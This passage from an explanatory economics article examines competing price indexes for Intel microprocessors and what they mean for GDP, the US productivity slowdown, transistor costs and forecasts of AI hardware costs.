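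Its quarterly estimates are also imprecise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first official regression, for January 2018, used 81 observations and estimated that prices rose by 0.7 percent. The standard error was about 6 percentage points, so the data were consistent with a substantial rise or fall.

### How new chips lower the index

Adams and Sawyer examined how such regressions behave when existing prices never change. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, Intel removed 13 chips from its desktop list, added 12, and left the prices of the other 79 unchanged. Adams and Sawyer added separate variables for entering and departing chips to a regression with PassMark and seven technical characteristics. The coefficient for entering chips was −0.315, so they were about 27 percent cheaper than continuing chips with the same measured characteristics.

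This is strong evidence that a matched-model index, which showed no change, missed a real improvement in value. But the 27 percent fall does not apply to prices in general, because entering chips made up only about an eighth of the new list. The standard time-dummy index fell by just 1.7 percent over the three months. The rest of the gain could reach the index only gradually, as new chips replaced old ones. Adams and Sawyer also chose a quarter with high turnover, so the gap may not be typical.

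An index that treated entering and departing chips separately fell slightly faster, by 2.1 percent. To find out whether BLS should prefer it, Adams and Sawyer created large artificial populations of chips whose prices and characteristics had the same averages as those of the real chips and similar relationships to one another. They drew many small samples from these populations and compared each sample's index with the index for the whole population. Even when they treated the population index with separate entry and exit variables as correct, the simpler time-dummy index came closer to it in samples of realistic size, with a typical error of 1.2 percentage points, against 1.4 for the more detailed index.

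The simpler index was slightly biased, but it varied less from sample to sample. For the late-2017 data, the more detailed index needed about 500 observations to become more accurate than the simpler one, and Intel's desktop list had 183. The simpler index also had the smallest error of the hedonic methods in simulations based on three other pairs of quarters, from 2012, 2014 and 2015. These tests can't detect improvements that the measured characteristics miss, because every index in them relies on the same characteristics.

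## What the dispute means for productivity and AI hardware forecasts

Measured US gross domestic product (GDP) is almost the same whether microprocessor prices fall by 42 percent a year or by 6 percent. The difference matters much more for the statistics of individual industries and for forecasts of computing costs based on a chip price index.

### Why GDP hardly changes

GDP counts final products, such as the computers that households and businesses buy. Most microprocessors are inputs to those products. Suppose chip makers sell $20 billion of chips a year to computer makers, who sell $100 billion of computers, and neither figure changes from year 1 to year 2. The price index for computers falls by 10 percent, so real computer output rises to $111.1 billion at year 1 prices. To find the computer makers' own contribution, statisticians subtract the real value of the chips from real computer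 output. The table shows the result for two chip price indexes, assuming for simplicity that chip makers buy no inputs.

| Real contribution | Year 1 | Year 2, chip index −6% | Year 2, chip index −42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $20.0bn | $21.3bn | $34.5bn |
| Computer makers | $80.0bn | $89.8bn | $76.6bn |
| Total | $100.0bn | $111.1bn | $111.1bn |

The total is the same with either chip index. With the faster-falling index, though, computer makers seem to have needed far more chips to build the same computers, so their contribution shrinks by 4 percent instead of growing by 12 percent, and chip makers get credit for the difference.

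Foreign trade is the exception, because GDP includes exported chips and subtracts imported ones. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel judged that net trade in chips was so small that using their preferred index would change real GDP growth only slightly.

They acknowledged in a Wellesley College press release, carried by Newswise, that their result also raised a puzzle. If chips had become so much cheaper, computers should have too, yet the official price index for computing equipment had been falling slowly. They suspected that this index might also be wrong. An error there would matter more for GDP, because computers are final products.

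### Can mismeasurement explain the productivity slowdown?

US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, according to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016). Without the slowdown, GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015, or $9,200 per person. Some economists suggested that much of the missing growth had occurred but the statistics had missed it, especially in digital technology.

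David Byrne, who had argued that the official chip index was badly wrong, tested whether measurement error explained the productivity slowdown and concluded that it did not. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf recalculated productivity growth with better price indexes for computers and communications equipment, rougher corrections for software and specialized equipment, and a broader measure of intangible investment. They also made approximate adjustments for internet access, online shopping, globalization and fracking. Together, the corrections made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger.

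This happened because the statistics had also missed growth before 2004. The effect of a price error on GDP depends on the size of the error and on how much of the product the country makes. Suppose prices are off by 5 percentage points a year in an industry that accounts for 2 percent of output. That takes 0.10 points off measured GDP growth. If the error grows to 8 points while the industry shrinks to 1 percent of output, it takes off only 0.08 points. The errors for computers and communications equipment did get somewhat worse after 2004, but by then US production of both had fallen sharply. For imported computers, a corrected price index raises real investment and real imports together, so GDP barely changes.

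The other adjustments were small compared with the slowdown in business-sector productivity growth, which was more than 1.75 percentage points a year. Better internet service and online shopping added about 0.05 points a year more to growth after 2004 than before, and fracking added another 0.05. Globalization had made growth from 1995 to 2004 look about 0.10 points a year too fast.

The economists also looked at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. The corrections matter even less here because, if computers improved faster than the official figures show, the businesses that make them produced more, but the businesses that use them also had more capital to work with.

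The pattern across industries supports the same conclusion. About two-thirds of industries had slower growth in total factor productivity from 2004 to 2013 than from 1995 to 2004. The slowdown was especially clear in wholesale and retail trade and in other industries whose output is relatively easy to measure. A shift toward services with slow productivity growth doesn't explain the slowdown, because the results hardly change when each industry's share of the economy is fixed at its 1987 level.

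Syverson tested the idea in other ways. If unrecorded digital output were responsible, the slowdown should be larger in countries that make or use more digital technology. Syverson's published version (2017) reports that productivity slowed in dozens of countries and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country made or used. Another test compares GDP with gross domestic income, which should in principle be equal. If companies paid workers to make products and then gave the products away, the wages would appear in income but the products would be missing from GDP. Measured income has exceeded measured GDP on average since 2004, but Syverson's working paper found that the gap opened before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

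Free services such as internet search may still be worth a great deal to the people who use them. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf treat most of that value as something people produce for themselves in their own time, like the enjoyment of playing soccer with their children. GDP has never included such things. This is partly a choice about what productivity should measure, and someone interested in overall welfare could reasonably choose differently. Even so, the economists found that the estimated gains were too small to make up for the slowdown in the market economy.

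Their corrections are weakest for software and specialized equipment, where good price indexes are hardest to build and the corrections rest partly on judgment. Technology spending has shifted toward these products, but an undetected error would have to be very large to close the gap. By 2015 the missing output equaled 24 percent of the business sector's actual output.

The chip dispute matters more for explaining why productivity slowed. Flamm points to earlier research that linked faster progress in chips to cheaper computers, wider computer use and faster productivity growth. If that research is right, he argues, a real slowdown in chip progress may be an important cause of the weak productivity growth that followed. He doesn't estimate how much of the productivity slowdown it would explain. Sichel drew the opposite lesson from his own index, saying in the Wellesley release that continued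 rapid progress in chips gave "hope for better times ahead".

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf offer an explanation for the productivity slowdown that doesn't depend on either view of chip prices. They suggest that businesses had already made the easiest gains from information technology by the mid-2000s. Retailers and their suppliers, for example, had reorganized to cut inventory, waste and staff. If so, chips could have kept getting cheaper at the old rate without producing another burst of productivity growth.

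### Halving times

For forecasts, small differences between annual rates build up quickly. If a price falls by a constant proportion r each year, the number of years it takes to halve is

halving time = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

The table applies this formula to several of the competing estimates. The last column shows what $100 worth of computing would cost after ten years at the same rate.

| Measure | Annual fall | Halving time | Cost after ten years |
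|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed score, early prices, 2009–13 | 42% | 1.3 years | $0.43 |
| Seven characteristics, early prices, 2009–13 | 14% | 4.6 years | $22 |
| Nine quality measures, 2009–13 | 9% | 7.3 years | $39 |
| Official PPI, 2009–13 | 6% | 11.2 years | $54 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 125 after ten years. None of the four estimates covers more than four years of price changes, so the last column shows how sensitive a forecast is to the choice of index rather than giving plausible predictions.

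### A hedonic index is not price per unit of performance

Someone planning to buy a fixed amount of computing usually wants to know how fast the price per unit of performance will fall. A hedonic index measures something different. When the benchmark score is the only measure of quality, the regression coefficient d equals the change in the average logarithm of price, minus b times the change in the average logarithm of the score. This equals the change in price per unit of performance only if b is 1, and Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated b at between 2.6 and 2.9 for 2009–13.

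When b is 2.6 and chip prices are flat, a 42 percent annual fall in the index means that a unit of performance gets only 19 percent cheaper each year. At that rate its price halves every 3.3 years, whereas the index halves every 1.3 years.

Which figure is more useful depends on the work. Some tasks can't be divided, so two slow chips can't replace one fast chip, and a buyer may reasonably pay much more than twice the price for double the speed. If the work splits easily across many chips, the buyer can double performance by buying a second chip. A value of b close to 1 then makes more sense, although extra chips also need more power, space and connections.

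Price per unit of performance can be calculated without a regression, but the result still depends on which chips and benchmark are used. The earlier estimate of a fall of about 31 percent a year, based on introductory prices and SPEC rate scores, implies a halving time of 1.9 years. It is rough because the price trend covers 2000–13 and the performance trend 2004–13, and because part of the fall in prices probably reflects a changing mix of chips. If introductory prices had not fallen, the 29 percent annual gain in performance would still have made each unit of performance about 22 percent cheaper a year.

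Flamm found slightly slower gains. The SPEC rate scores of Intel's desktop chips rose by about 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2012 and by 24 to 25 percent a year from 2013 to mid-2016, with no further slowdown after 2012. If chip prices had stayed constant, a unit of performance would have become about 20 percent cheaper each year, halving in price roughly every three years.

PassMark scores give a lower figure. The price per point fell about 10 percent a year from early 2009 to late 2019 for the $200 to $299 chips discussed earlier. It fell at almost the same rate for chips listed at $300 to $399, whose average score rose from 4,221 to 13,712 in Adams and Sawyer's data. In both groups the price per point halved in a little over six years.

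It isn't clear why the PassMark figures are so much lower than the SPEC ones. The PassMark figures cover a later period, keep the price range fixed and include every chip on the list, not just new models. The tests also differ. SPEC results depend partly on the computer's memory and on its compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, so better compilers may account for some of the measured gain. For chips like these, an estimate that price per unit of performance halves every two to six years is easier to defend than one of 1.3 or 11 years.

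### What it costs to make a transistor

Production costs are another way to judge whether price declines were likely to continue. Flamm calculates the cost of a transistor, the basic switch in a chip, by multiplying the cost of processing silicon per unit area by the area of a transistor. Each new generation of manufacturing technology traditionally halved that area. If the processing cost per unit area stayed the same, the cost of a transistor would fall by 21 percent a year with a new generation every three years, and by 29 percent a year with one every two years.

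Processing did become more expensive with each generation, but manufacturers occasionally offset the increase by moving to larger silicon wafers, which carry more chips. The last such move was around 2002. In 2005 the industry expected another when it reached the 22-nanometer generation, but Intel introduced that generation in 2012 without it. (The names of the generations refer loosely to the size of the smallest features.)

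Intel published two conflicting accounts of its costs, one for investors in 2012 and another in 2015. Flamm read the numbers off Intel's graphs and calculated the annual change in cost per transistor from each generation to the next.

| Generation | Year introduced | Intel's 2012 account | Intel's 2015 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | −31.5% | −12.0% |
| 65 nm | 2006 | −30.1% | −15.6% |
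| 45 nm | 2007 | −27.9% | −18.1% |
| 32 nm | 2010 | −17.9% | −14.2% |
| 22 nm | 2012 | −18.3% | −13.0% |
| 14 nm | 2014 | — | −19.2% |

In the 2012 account, costs fall by around 30 percent a year until 2007 and then much more slowly. In the 2015 account, costs never fall that fast, and the latest decline is the fastest. The change in wafer size may explain part of the difference in the first row, but it can't explain the differences in the later rows. From the 90-nanometer generation to the 22-nanometer one, the cost of a transistor falls by 89 percent in the 2012 account and by 74 percent in the 2015 account.

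Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of transistor density. It once calculated density from the transistor count and area of its actual chips, but later seems to have used a theoretical figure that leaves out the extra space needed for wiring. He also finds it suspicious that, in the 2015 account, the area per transistor shrinks by exactly 38 percent in each of five successive generations. This suggests that Intel drew a trend line instead of reporting measurements. The 2015 figures are therefore poor evidence that costs were falling faster again, and Intel seems to have published no new ones since late 2017.

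Delays also slowed the decline in the cost of a transistor. Intel expected its 10-nanometer generation to cut that cost by 41 percent, but shipped it in volume only in late 2019, more than five years after the previous generation. Flamm calculates that the delay reduced the annual decline from 21 percent to 9.7 percent. The 21 percent figure looks too high, because his dates have the original schedule running from the third quarter of 2014 to the fourth quarter of 2017, which implies a decline of about 15 percent a year. Slowing from 15 percent to 9.7 percent is still a substantial change.

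Even so, slower cost declines can't fully explain why prices fell so slowly. Intel's figures show the cost of a transistor falling by at least 12 percent a year in every generation up to 2014, whereas Flamm's hedonic index fell by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010. Flamm accepts that Intel may have passed on less of its savings. Around 2010 the company began pushing hard to raise its profit margins, when competition from AMD had weakened. If higher margins held up prices for a few years, that period is a poor guide to the long-run trend, because margins can't keep rising indefinitely.

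It also became harder to use all of a chip's transistors at once. Smaller transistors no longer needed proportionately less power, so a chip could overheat if all its cores ran at full speed. Researchers projected that by 2018, as much as half of a chip might have to be switched off at any given time. The cost of a transistor can therefore fall faster than the cost of useful computing.

### What carries over to AI chips

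The competing indexes don't measure the graphics processors and other specialized chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI systems. Byrne and his two co-authors thought microprocessors were probably a rough guide to other chips, such as those in smartphones and tablets. That connection is too loose to justify using either index's annual rate of price decline, 42 percent or 6 percent, as a forecast for AI hardware.

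Manufacturing cost is a more direct link, because different kinds of chips depend on the same technology. According to Flamm, Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics chips and rely on outside manufacturers, skipped the 20/22-nanometer generation. They had introduced 28-nanometer graphics processors in 2011 and didn't move to a newer generation until 2016. Both companies had complained that their production costs were no longer falling as they used to.

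Fixed costs had also risen sharply. The set of masks used to print a chip's pattern onto silicon cost $450,000 to $700,000 for the 130-nanometer generation and an estimated $10 million to $18 million for the 14-nanometer generation. Intel could spread this cost over hundreds of millions of processors a year, but a company making a specialized chip with small sales could not. The effect on AI chips therefore depends heavily on how many of each design a company sells.

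The price trend for memory, which AI systems also need in large amounts, changed even more sharply. In the Bank of Korea's export price index, the price of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, fell by about 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year until the end of 2016.

Flamm warns that the most optimistic expectations for cloud computing and machine intelligence assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper and more efficient as it did in the past. He predicts at one point that the cost of computing will fall much more slowly, but in his conclusion he writes that without major improvements in software, costs and energy use per computation are unlikely to fall, or even to stay constant, as capacity grows. His evidence better supports the first prediction, since his benchmark data show desktop chips still improving by about a quarter each year up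 to 2016.

Forecasting AI hardware requires price and performance data for AI chips, which raise some of the same problems as the microprocessor indexes. Suppose a new chip costs the same as the old one and performs twice as many operations per second, but only because it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The calculated price per operation has halved, but a user whose calculations need 16-bit numbers has gained nothing. Even a user who can switch may gain little if the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. An estimate based only on peak operations per second can therefore go wrong in much the same way as an index based only on SPEC speed.

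Rental prices cover electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit as well as the chip, so they can move differently from purchase prices. Adams and Sawyer note that earlier research found that most price changes in cloud computing, as in Intel's lists, happen when new products replace old ones. A matched-model index of rental prices could therefore miss much of the saving from switching to newer hardware.
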